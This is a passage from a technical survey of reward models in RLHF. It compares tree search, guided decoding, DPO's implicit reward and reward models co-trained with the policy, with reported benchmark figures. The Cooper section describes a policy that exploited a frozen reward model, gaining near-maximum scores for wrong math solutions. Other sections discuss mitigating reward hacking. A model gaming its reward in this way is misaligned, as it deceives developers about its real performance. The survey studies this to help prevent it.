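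PPO-MCTS was also compared with other ways to get more reward on the positive-text task. Lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable to another language model, which is a rough measure of fluency.

| Method | Success (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PPO policy, one sample | 52.4 | 3.57 |
| Best-of-50, value model chooses | 51.5 | 3.56 |
| Best-of-50, reward model chooses | 72.2 | 3.58 |
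| PPO with 4 times more training steps | 75.5 | 3.87 |
| PPO with 9 times more training steps | 86.3 | 4.12 |
| Tree search with the reward model | 81.0 | 3.80 |
| PPO-MCTS | 86.7 | 3.42 |
| PPO-MCTS after 4 times more training steps | 96.2 | 3.72 |

The paper's main results use the value model to pick the best-of-n answer, which makes best-of-n look useless. Using the reward model is fairer, and it shrinks the search's lead over best-of-n from 35 points to 15. The value model probably chooses badly because PPO never trains it to score a complete answer. The reward model has the opposite weakness, since it isn't trained to score partial answers.

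Longer PPO training nearly matched the search's success rate but produced less fluent text. Guiding the search with the reward model worked fairly well here, even though that model wasn't trained on unfinished text. But for the chatbot, this gave a slightly lower average reward than no search.

Some of the gain also came from settings other than the value model. With one simulation and one candidate token, the method always takes the policy's most likely token, which succeeded 64 percent of the time, though the outputs were nearly identical. In one test with ten simulations, flattening the policy's probabilities so that the search tried less likely tokens raised success from 67 to 84 percent.

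Each simulation runs the policy once and the value model once. If the two models are the same size, generating a token with S simulations takes about 2S times as long as usual, or 100 times as long with 50 simulations. Reusing part of the tree for the next token reduces this somewhat. Best-of-50 with an equally large reward model takes about as much computation, but it can generate all 50 answers in parallel. Tree search has to wait for the result of each simulation before choosing which branch to explore next. At 20 simulations per token, a 256-token chatbot answer takes 5,120 simulations.

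### Steering without a tree

A simpler option is to adjust the policy's probabilities directly. The ideal RLHF policy has an exact token-by-token form:

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( V(s′) / β ) / Z(s)

V(s′) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions of s′. Z(s) now sums over the vocabulary instead of every possible text, so a program can compute it, but V is difficult to estimate.

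Suppose that answers A and B in the earlier example begin with the same word and C begins with another. The reference model begins with C's word 10 percent of the time, and the ideal policy 34 percent. Replacing V with the average reward of the completions gives 37 percent, and replacing it with the reward of the best completion gives 23 percent. A reward model that scores all unfinished text at 0 leaves the figure at 10 percent.

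ARGS (2024) uses an ordinary reward model's score in place of V. As Rashid and colleagues describe it, ARGS tries each of the policy's most likely next tokens and adds the reward model's score, multiplied by a constant, to the token's log probability. Reward-augmented decoding (2023) trains a scorer to predict a full-answer reward model's score from unfinished text. In controlled decoding, the frozen policy writes answers, a reward model scores them, and a separate value function learns to predict those scores from unfinished text.

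Rashid and colleagues trained a reward model on the beginnings of answers, labelling a beginning as preferred if the full answer was preferred. In their tests, guiding generation with this model worked better than ARGS and controlled decoding, and about as well as training the policy with PPO. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes scoring an unfinished answer by its best possible completion. As the example shows, this can overrate a beginning that has only one good completion if the policy rarely writes that completion.

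A value function trained on the original policy's answers also suffers from distribution shift, because guidance changes the answers it evaluates. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retraining the value function on guided answers. The method first samples four answers per prompt, scores them with the reward model and trains a value function. It then uses the value function to guide the policy, whose weights never change, scores the new answers and trains the value function again.

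On dialogue, using a search that compares short blocks of text, ARGS reached an average reward of 2.1, and two methods that fit a value function once reached about 2.7. The new method reached 2.8 before refitting its value function and 3.1 after. Another round of refitting added only 0.05. On summarization, refitting raised the reward from 4.25 to 4.3. GPT-4 preferred the guided dialogue answers to the original policy's 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for the better of the two value-function methods. The reward model stayed fixed, so refitting the value function cannot correct the reward model's mistakes.

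Like InstructGPT's value model, these value functions can be much smaller than the policy. Liu, Li and colleagues used one with 1 billion parameters to guide an 8-billion-parameter policy. If the program reuses earlier computation, scoring 20 candidates for each token adds about two and a half times the computation needed to write the token. Intervening at every fourth token made generation 4.4 times faster than intervening at every token, with similar or better rewards. A value function trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers also raised the rewards of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so a developer may not need a new value function for each policy.

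| Method | Stored beside the policy | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-MCTS | Value model, and the reference model for the KL penalty | S runs of the policy and S of the value model per token |
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model | One score per candidate token |
| Reward-augmented decoding | Scorer trained to match a reward model | One score per candidate token |
| Controlled decoding | Value function trained on the policy's answers | One score per candidate token or block |
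| Evolutionary Guided Decoding | Value function, refitted to guided answers | The same, plus new answers and training for each refit |

### Restoring a value model after GRPO

GRPO trains no value model, so developers who use it have none to keep. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, estimates that leaving out the value model and its optimizer data frees close to half of a training run's memory, so developers would need a strong reason to bring it back.

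PPO's value model may also be a poor guide for long reasoning. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the policy's chance of success at several points in an answer by having the policy finish the answer many times from each point. It then checked whether the value model correctly predicted if that chance rose or fell between points. The value model was right 50.3 percent of the time early in training and 45.9 percent at the end. The paper's redesigned value model reached only 52.7 percent in a test with a fixed policy, though training with it raised math scores by 7 to 8 points over standard PPO. Search compares alternative next steps rather than successive ones, but a value model that can't predict whether a step helped is unlikely to rank alternatives well.

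DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1, hoping to improve the policy by repeatedly training it on the results. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that text has far more possible continuations than chess, that limiting the branches left the search stuck on mediocre solutions, and that a precise value model was hard to train. DeepSeek still concluded that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers at inference.

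Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model to guide generation. They cut math solutions at random points, had a small reasoning model finish them, and trained the value model to predict whether the result would be correct. At inference, the policy writes two versions of the next 4,096 tokens, and the program keeps the one with the higher value. Many such searches run in parallel, and the program chooses the final answer by a vote weighted by the value model's scores.

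With a budget of 256 solutions per problem, a steered policy of the same size averaged 45.7 percent on four math contests. Majority voting scored 39.7 percent, and voting weighted by the value model, without steering, scored 43.2 percent. Steering therefore added 2.5 of the six points gained. Scoring blocks added less than 1 percent to the computation, but scoring smaller blocks gave worse results. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, the lead over majority voting shrank to 1.4 points, probably because that policy's reasoning differed from the value model's training data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues expect to need new value models as policies improve.

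Another approach scores finished solutions but doesn't guide generation. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) trained the policy to solve math problems and to judge whether a given solution is correct. A solution's score is the probability that the policy answers "Yes" when asked if it is correct. On one math benchmark, choosing among solutions by this score matched the accuracy of using an untrained judge, with up to 32 times less computation. PPO's value model worked less well as a verifier, even when the team averaged its predictions over the whole solution. But with GRPO, putting more weight on verification raised the accuracy of the judgments from about 50 to 80 percent and lowered the accuracy of single solutions from about 54 to 35 percent. A related algorithm, which also has no value model, largely avoided this trade-off.

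Tree search is also difficult for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions, because exploring an alternative requires restoring the computer to an earlier state, which is often impractical. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing between possible actions before running any of them. At each turn, one language model proposes four or eight actions, and another, the judge, picks the one to carry out. Success on long command-line tasks rose by 5 to 10 percent without any value model. The judges were stronger agents than the models they guided, so some of the gain may come from the judges' own ability to solve the tasks. Bhandari and colleagues consider the method too expensive for practical use at present, because every turn requires several proposals and a judgment.

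## Direct preference optimization: a reward model inside the policy

Best-of-n and guided generation both need a scorer in addition to the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy's own probabilities to score answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This leaves no reward model to discard, and the finished policy can in principle both write and judge answers. It usually judges less accurately than a separate reward model, and researchers disagree about why.

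### Deriving the loss

Taking logarithms in the formula for the ideal RLHF policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss subtracts one answer's reward from another's. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is below the true reward by log Z(x), which is 0.77, so B is still 1 above A, and C is still 1 above B.

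DPO puts the log ratios of the policy in training, π, into the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y_preferred | x) / π_ref(y_preferred | x) ] − β log[ π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x) ] )

The policy is initially a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios start at zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the labeler's choice gets a predicted probability of 0.73 when the preferred answer's log ratio exceeds the rejected answer's by 10. For answers of 100 tokens, the policy can reach that difference by making each token of the preferred answer about 5 percent more probable and each token of the rejected answer about 5 percent less probable.

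DPO weights each pair's update by how wrong the policy's current ranking is. The weight is 0.5 at the start of training, close to 1 if the policy ranks the pair badly wrong, and close to 0 if it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the policy to degenerate.

DPO needs two networks instead of PPO's four, and the policy generates no answers during training. Developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once, before training, because the answers in the dataset never change.

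Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function can be represented by some policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The proof considers all conceivable policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network will learn the right one from a limited number of comparisons.

In the first experiments, DPO did better than PPO at summarization. On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. In dialogue, DPO did about as well as using a learned reward model to choose the best of 128 answers. The largest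 policies had 6 billion parameters, and the team left open how well DPO generalizes compared with learning an explicit reward function.

### Using the policy as a judge

The policy's implicit reward for an answer is β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], so a developer has to keep the reference model to compute it at inference. If the policy wrote the answer, it has already computed its own probabilities, so scoring takes one pass through the reference model. DPO saves memory in training, but keeping the implicit reward can take more memory than keeping a separate reward model, because the reference model is as large as the policy. For a 175-billion-parameter policy, it would mean storing another 175 billion parameters, whereas InstructGPT's reward model had only 6 billion.

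An answer's log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the policy can also score unfinished answers. For an ideal policy, the running total would equal how much V, the exact value for guiding generation, has changed since the start of the answer. Real training may not achieve this. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a mismatch in a related method, which fits the total for a complete answer to a correctness label but uses partial totals at inference.

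A policy's implicit reward can also rank two answers correctly while the policy still writes the worse one more often. In the three-answer example, C has a higher implicit reward than B, but the ideal policy writes B more often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that such cases break the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, because DPO's derivation assumes that the ideal policy makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. The example counts against this argument because it violates that assumption, yet the log ratios still recover the reward gaps exactly.

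Yang and colleagues are still right to warn that DPO training can stall before the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one. The loss measures change from the reference model, so it falls if the rejected answer goes from 1,000 times as probable as the preferred one to 100 times. As the loss falls, the updates shrink. Yang and colleagues propose adding constraints to prevent the stall.

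### How accurate is the implicit reward?

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which have their own scoring layer. They started from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and trained both kinds of reward model on each of three preference datasets. They then tested each reward model on held-out comparisons from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

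On familiar data, the explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments, essentially a tie. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate more than 90 percent of the time, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at most. The implicit reward also did worse in separate tests that changed only the prompts or only the source of the answers.

These differences are modest, but they affected training. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter DPO policy for two more rounds. In each round, the policy answered new prompts, a scorer ranked the answers, and the team used DPO to train the policy on the rankings. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of instruction following rose from 10.1 to 13.9 percent when the explicit reward model ranked the answers, but only to 11.1 percent when the policy's own implicit reward was used.

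Implicit rewards also score low on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether reward models can adapt to diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4, while explicit reward models of about the same size scored between 61.9 and 70.0. The models had different training data, so the comparison is less informative than a controlled experiment.

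In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds of scorer started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons with the same type of loss. The table shows their average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
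| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did much worse than the explicit model when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and as well or better when the subject changed, so "worse on unfamiliar data" is too broad a summary. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found a tie, while this study found a ten-point gap for chat. The two results may differ partly because Lin and colleagues gave DPO twice as many passes through the data as the explicit model.

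Razin and colleagues attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on particular tokens. An explicit reward model computes its score from the list of numbers that summarizes the whole answer. Suppose that training changes only the scoring layer. One update on a comparison then changes the reward of any other answer in proportion to

h · (h_preferred − h_rejected)

where each h is the list of numbers for an answer. Two answers with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, so if one gains reward, the other usually does too.

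The implicit reward lacks this property. Suppose that answers are one word long and that training changes only the unembedding layer, which has a separate set of weights for each word. If labelers prefer "Yes" to "No", the loss depends only on the weights for those two words. The update doesn't change the weights for "Certainly" and "Never", so the policy learns nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on words absent from the training answers stays at 50 percent, however long training continues. With longer answers, accuracy can fall below chance, because raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning.

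One experiment trained explicit reward models and implicit rewards to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100 percent accurate, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time. The implicit rewards favored the agreeing sentences used in training, but the update had pushed other agreeing sentences below the disagreeing ones.

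Two other differences between the scorers did not explain the gap. The gap remained when the team removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they trained explicit models on the summaries at every token instead of only the last.

### Why a separate reward model can train a better policy

A separate reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and the answers that a policy samples during reinforcement learning contain no new human judgments. Training through a separate reward model can therefore lose information about human preferences but can't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy under idealized conditions, including perfect optimization and a reward model and policy that can represent the same set of reward functions.

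*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared the two routes on summarizing Reddit posts and found different results. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human comparisons. For the reward model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the DPO loss was applied to the best and worst. Both routes used the same loss and settings, and differed only in the pairs of summaries they trained on. The win rates below are percentages against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge.

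| Training | Policy with 1.4 billion parameters | Policy with 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the reward model's rankings, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the reward model's rankings, from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the smaller policy only to 52.2, so extra training steps don't account for the difference.

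Swamy and colleagues propose that judging is easier to learn than generating. In a maze, for example, a model can judge routes by learning only that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, but to find a route it has to learn which direction is best at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A reward model trained on limited data should therefore learn a fairly simple standard of quality. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by such a standard, while DPO has to search among all policies.

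If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than generating. The team tested two such cases with the smaller policy. For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9 to 23.2 percent. The other test measured quality by ROUGE-L, the overlap with a hidden human-written summary. Anyone who knew that summary well enough to judge by it could copy it. Here the reward model did not improve the score, which went from 0.354 to 0.352.

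Two other explanations had less support. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the reward model's rankings added about half a point, so the benefit did not come simply from having more training pairs. The reward model still helped when all the comparisons came from the fine-tuned policy's own summaries, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on an unusually varied dataset.

The team also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries almost as well as one of equal size. This supports InstructGPT's design in the case of summarization, but the studies of chat and creative writing described earlier found that training with larger judges produced better policies.

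Swamy and colleagues describe their account as the one they could not disprove, and they tested it on one task with fairly small models. Razin and colleagues dispute part of it. They trained an implicit reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. The implicit reward model was right on 99.3 percent of new examples, slightly more than an explicit reward model, but its policy produced no correct routes.

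This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the relative change in a response's probability. With β = 1, a policy can rank every correct answer a full point above every incorrect one even if it has raised the total probability of correct answers only from one in a billion to less than three in a billion. A policy's implicit reward can therefore be accurate even if the policy rarely generates correct answers. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain why DPO trains worse policies, but not that it explains why DPO's implicit rewards are less accurate. The ROUGE-L result also fits their explanation, since sensitivity to exact wording does no harm when quality is measured by exact wording.

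*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) refines the claim that a policy has more to learn than a reward model. It shows that a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Suppose again that answers A and B begin with the same word and C with another. A reward model needs to learn only the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The ideal policy must also lower the probability of the shared first word from 90 to 66 percent, and the 66 percent depends on all three rewards and on how often the reference model writes each answer.

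They prove that this can make DPO need more data. In their example, an answer has two tokens and d measurable features, of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward-learning method scales as k log(d)/n, while DPO's scales as d/n. If 10 of 1,000 features affect the reward, DPO needs roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constants. The reward-learning method must exploit the small number of relevant features to achieve this, and a version that is practical to compute has a weaker guarantee. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

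Shi and colleagues also show that DPO can produce the better policy when the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the policy is not. They cite InstructGPT, whose reward model was smaller than its policy, as an example of such a mismatch in capacity, and suggest that a weak reward model helps explain why DPO beat PPO in one of the original experiments.

### What this means for merging the two roles

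DPO shows that one network can be both a policy and a reward model, but both roles depend on the same probabilities. A developer therefore can't correct the implicit reward model without also changing what the policy writes, and any further training of the policy changes the implicit rewards.

A DPO policy's implicit reward is still of some use at inference. Swamy and colleagues found that using it to select among several samples improved the policy's summaries. Selecting with a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons worked significantly better.

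Much of the weakness may come from how DPO extracts the judgment rather than from sharing weights. Razin and colleagues also tested generative reward models, which scored an answer by the probability they gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether it was good. These models can still write, but they had the same advantages over implicit rewards as explicit reward models did. A merged network would therefore probably judge better by answering a question about an answer's quality than by using the probability it gives to the answer itself. But the experiment trained these models only as judges, so it doesn't show whether a network can learn to judge this way without becoming a worse writer.

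## Cooper: updating a separate reward model at every training step

A DPO policy's implicit reward changes with every policy update, but the updates bring no new evidence about which answers are good. Cooper (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm from Zhejiang University, keeps the reward model as a separate network and gives it new evidence at every training step. Human labelers could hardly work at that pace, but Cooper trains on math problems with known answers, so a program can supply the labels.

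### A reward model that reads the reference answer

The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. It takes a problem, the known answer (the reference answer) and the policy's solution, and scores the solution's correctness between 0 and 1. It only has to find the solution's final answer and check whether it is equivalent to the reference answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

To train the reward model, Hong and colleagues had 11 language models solve 5,917 problems. They then labeled the roughly 65,000 solutions in two ways, using a 4-billion-parameter language model and Math-Verify, a rule-based checker that extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. They kept the 58,738 solutions on which the two agreed. On the math part of VerifyBench, a test of this kind of judgment, the trained reward model was right 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.9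 percent for Math-Verify. Ordinary reward models, which don't see the reference answer, were right about half the time.

### One training step

Each step of Cooper updates the policy and then the reward model:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem in the batch.
2. The reward model scores every solution, and GRPO updates the policy on these scores, with a small KL penalty.
3. From the 16 solutions, the program picks at random one that Math-Verify accepts.
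4. An assistant language model rewrites that solution into a wrong one of similar length. If Math-Verify doesn't reject the result, the assistant tries again.
5. The program updates the reward model on this pair with the Bradley–Terry loss, which raises the score of the accepted solution relative to the corrupted one. It skips any problem for which it has no valid pair.

Math-Verify suits the third step because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. On VerifyBench it accepted 360 solutions, of which 345 (96 percent) were correct. But it accepted only 63 percent of the 549 correct solutions in the test. It often fails to extract an answer written in an unexpected form.

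Those misses do more damage when the checker supplies the policy's reward. Suppose 8 of 16 solutions are correct and Math-Verify accepts 5 of them. GRPO gives the 5 an advantage of 1.48 and the other 11 an advantage of −0.67, so training makes the three correct solutions that Math-Verify rejected less probable. Cooper needs only one accepted solution per problem, and its reward model scores all 16.

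Math-Verify's rejections are less reliable. Of the 738 solutions it rejected on VerifyBench, 204 (28 percent) were correct, which is a good reason not to treat the policy's rejected solutions as wrong examples. Cooper does rely on a rejection to confirm that a corrupted solution is wrong, but the risk of error is probably smaller there because the assistant starts from a solution that Math-Verify could read and is instructed to reach a wrong result. A correct solution should be mislabeled as wrong only if the assistant keeps the answer but changes its form.

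The assistant that writes the corrupted solutions is the same small model that the policy started from. Its rewrites may also have a recognizable style, so the reward model could learn to detect rewriting instead of errors. The reward model never trains on the policy's own wrong solutions, which is where reward hacking would appear. Hong and colleagues don't test whether either problem affects the reward model.

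### Better than a frozen reward model, barely better than the checker

Hong and colleagues trained two small policies on 10,000 problems, with ten passes through the data. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five math benchmarks, with eight solutions sampled per problem.

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93 | 38.50 |
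| Frozen reward model | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Math-Verify alone | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Cooper | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With the frozen reward model, both policies ended up much worse than they began. The Qwen model's score fell by 16 percentage points, or 29 percent in relative terms, which Hong and colleagues mistakenly call a 16 percent relative decrease. The real fall may be larger, because the five benchmark scores published for that policy average 29.2, not the reported 38.91. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The Llama figures are consistent.

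The Qwen policy began to collapse around step 120. Its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 58 percent to below 52 and finished at 29.7, while its score from the reward model rose to nearly 1.0. The policy had learned to get nearly the maximum score for wrong solutions. Under Cooper, the average score stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

Cooper's final accuracy on MATH500 was 58.05 percent, about what the policy trained with a fixed reward model had reached just before it collapsed. Stopping that run in time might therefore have given about the same accuracy on this benchmark without updating the reward model. The KL penalty was also very weak (β = 0.001), and Hong and colleagues don't report whether a stronger one would have prevented the collapse. Updating the reward model clearly reduced the risk of collapse in long training, but there is little evidence that it raised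 the policy's peak accuracy.

The updates did not damage the reward model's general accuracy, which stayed around 89.7 percent on VerifyBench throughout training, varying by less than half a point. But the policy had exploited the frozen reward model even though that model scored 89.4 percent on the same test.

Cooper beat Math-Verify alone by only half a point on each policy. It was ahead on four of the five benchmarks both times, which suggests a real gain, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, and half a point could easily be chance. Math-Verify is probably also a better source of reward than its 63 percent suggests, because a policy trained with it can learn to write answers in the form Math-Verify recognizes.

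A more accurate judge could produce a gain of this size without co-training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes a test in which model-based verifiers did 2.0 percent better on average than Math-Verify over 450 steps of reinforcement learning on science and math tasks.

### Does updating itself help?

Cooper's updates adapt the reward model to the current policy's solutions and keep adding Math-Verify's verdicts to the reward. The frozen reward model had neither advantage during training, so the experiment can't show which one prevented the collapse. Hong and colleagues didn't try two tests that could help settle this. The first would give the reward model the same number of extra pairs, all made from the starting policy's solutions, and the second would combine a frozen reward model's score with Math-Verify's verdict.

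A frozen reward model can remain useful for some time, although the Cooper paper calls reward hacking a fundamental problem with static reward models. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic as the reward, with no verifier. Training was as steady as the supervised baseline for the 300 steps of the main comparison. The runs that used continuous scores declined later, as the policy exploited the critic's remaining length bias.

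In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) updated a 3-billion-parameter reward model during reinforcement learning without outside evidence. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score clearly above this prediction count as good, those clearly below count as bad, and training pushes the two groups' scores further apart. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's average accuracy on six tests rose from 76.0 to 77.3 percent. It reached only 76.5 percent when they froze the policy, so the changing policy's answers were more useful than those of a fixed one.

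The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, was 51.7 percent with the original reward model and 53.3 percent with co-training. A new policy trained with the finished reward model from co-training did best, at 54.2 percent. In this experiment, co-training seems to have helped mainly by producing a better reward model, which could benefit a policy that wasn't trained alongside it. The differences are small, and a language model judged the answers. Training a reward model on its own scores also provides no way to detect its confident errors.

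Developers can also correct a reward model's mistakes without changing its weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to periodically read the policy's answers and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. A judge then applied the penalties to every answer. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The penalties still helped after the team retrained the reward model on the habits already found.

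### RL Tango: a verifier that writes out its judgments

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to train two separate 7-billion-parameter models, a policy and a verifier. The verifier reads a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer. It writes an assessment of each step, marks the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.

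The outside truth is the known final answer, which provides rewards for both models. The verifier earns 1 point when its overall verdict is right, plus a bonus for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The policy earns 1 point for a correct final answer. If its solution has K steps, it also gains 1/K for each step the verifier approves and loses 1/K for each step it rejects. GRPO turns the two kinds of reward into separate advantages, which the system combines as

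A = (1 − α) A_answer + α A_steps

The weight α starts at 0.1 and decays to 0.001 to reduce the risk of reward hacking, so the verifier has almost no influence by the end. The verifier gets one update for every three updates to the policy.

After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1 percent on five math benchmarks, compared with 37.0 percent for GRPO with the known answers alone. The gains were similar with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Some of these benchmarks are very small, and the policy answered each problem only once. On the 2025 AIME, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 percent is three more correct answers. But accuracy also rose from 74.6 to 81.4 percent on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. The comparison doesn't account for the compute used to run and train the verifier.

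This gain is much larger than Cooper's, perhaps because RL Tango's verifier also indicates which steps went wrong, which final answers don't show. Cooper's reward model gives only one score per solution, as Math-Verify does.

The researchers tested the value of co-training on a simple task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. When they froze the verifier, the policy made no progress for the first 20 steps and ended up less accurate than with plain GRPO. When they froze the policy, the verifier soon stopped improving. Training both gave the best results. However, the frozen verifier had been trained only briefly, mainly to learn the output format, and its judgments of steps were inaccurate. The test therefore shows that a poor fixed verifier can hurt the policy, but a good one might have worked well.

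The verifier also nearly failed during co-training. Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, so the verifier learned to label every solution incorrect. The researchers fixed this by giving more weight to correct or incorrect solutions, whichever were rarer.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* describes the opposite imbalance. Its reward model learns from checked final answers during training, and on easy prompts most of the policy's answers are correct. The remedy is again to balance right and wrong answers. If a fraction μ of the answers to a prompt are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 1 − μ and each wrong answer a weight of μ. With seven correct answers out of eight, the seven have a combined weight of 0.875, the same as the single wrong one. The method also shifts the boundary between right and wrong according to the prompt's difficulty. Cooper avoids the imbalance by using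 one right and one wrong solution per problem.

Balancing can't help if the policy no longer makes the mistakes that the verifier needs to recognize. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study a verifier that checks one of two requirements, such as whether a math answer has the right format as well as the right value. They measure how often it scores a fully successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. If a fraction q of the failed answers already meet the verifier's requirement, a perfect verifier gets

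1 − q/2

because it ties on those answers and ranks the rest correctly. In one experiment, training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42 to 98 percent. This raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, and a perfect format verifier's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance. A developer might conclude that the verifier had become outdated and retrain it on the policy's latest answers, which contain almost no format errors to learn from.

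In a test with electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made the verifier worse at verifying, and keeping examples of the failures that would otherwise have been missing from the data prevented this. Cooper's corrupted solutions might offer similar protection, since the assistant model can produce wrong solutions however good the policy becomes. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the assistant model's errors resembled those the reward model has to detect.

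### RACE: updating the grading criteria

Most open-ended tasks have no checked answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes RACE, a method that uses no human labels or answer checkers. One 8-billion-parameter model writes both the answers and the criteria for scoring them, and training alternates between improving the two. A separate, frozen 1.7-billion-parameter judge scores the answers against the criteria.

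During policy training, the model writes one set of criteria and eight answers for each prompt, and the judge scores the answers. A group whose scores are all the same gives GRPO no training signal, so RACE checks why the scores are so close. If the answers are nearly identical, RACE ignores the group. If the answers differ, it attributes the close scores to the criteria and saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

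Once enough groups have uniformly high scores, RACE switches to training the criteria. The model writes eight new sets of criteria for each saved prompt, and the judge uses each set to score the two saved answers. The reward for a set is

clip( m_new / max(|m_old|, 0.05), −1, 1 )

where m_old is the original difference between the two scores and m_new is the difference under the new criteria. If m_old is 0.02, criteria that give a difference of 0.04 earn 0.8, and criteria that reverse the order by 0.03 earn −0.6. When this reward stops improving, RACE returns to training the policy.

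Training therefore rewards the new criteria for ranking the same answer higher as the old ones did. If the old criteria ranked the worse answer higher, training reinforces the mistake. The frozen judge is the only check from outside the model being trained, and it also relies on the criteria it is given.

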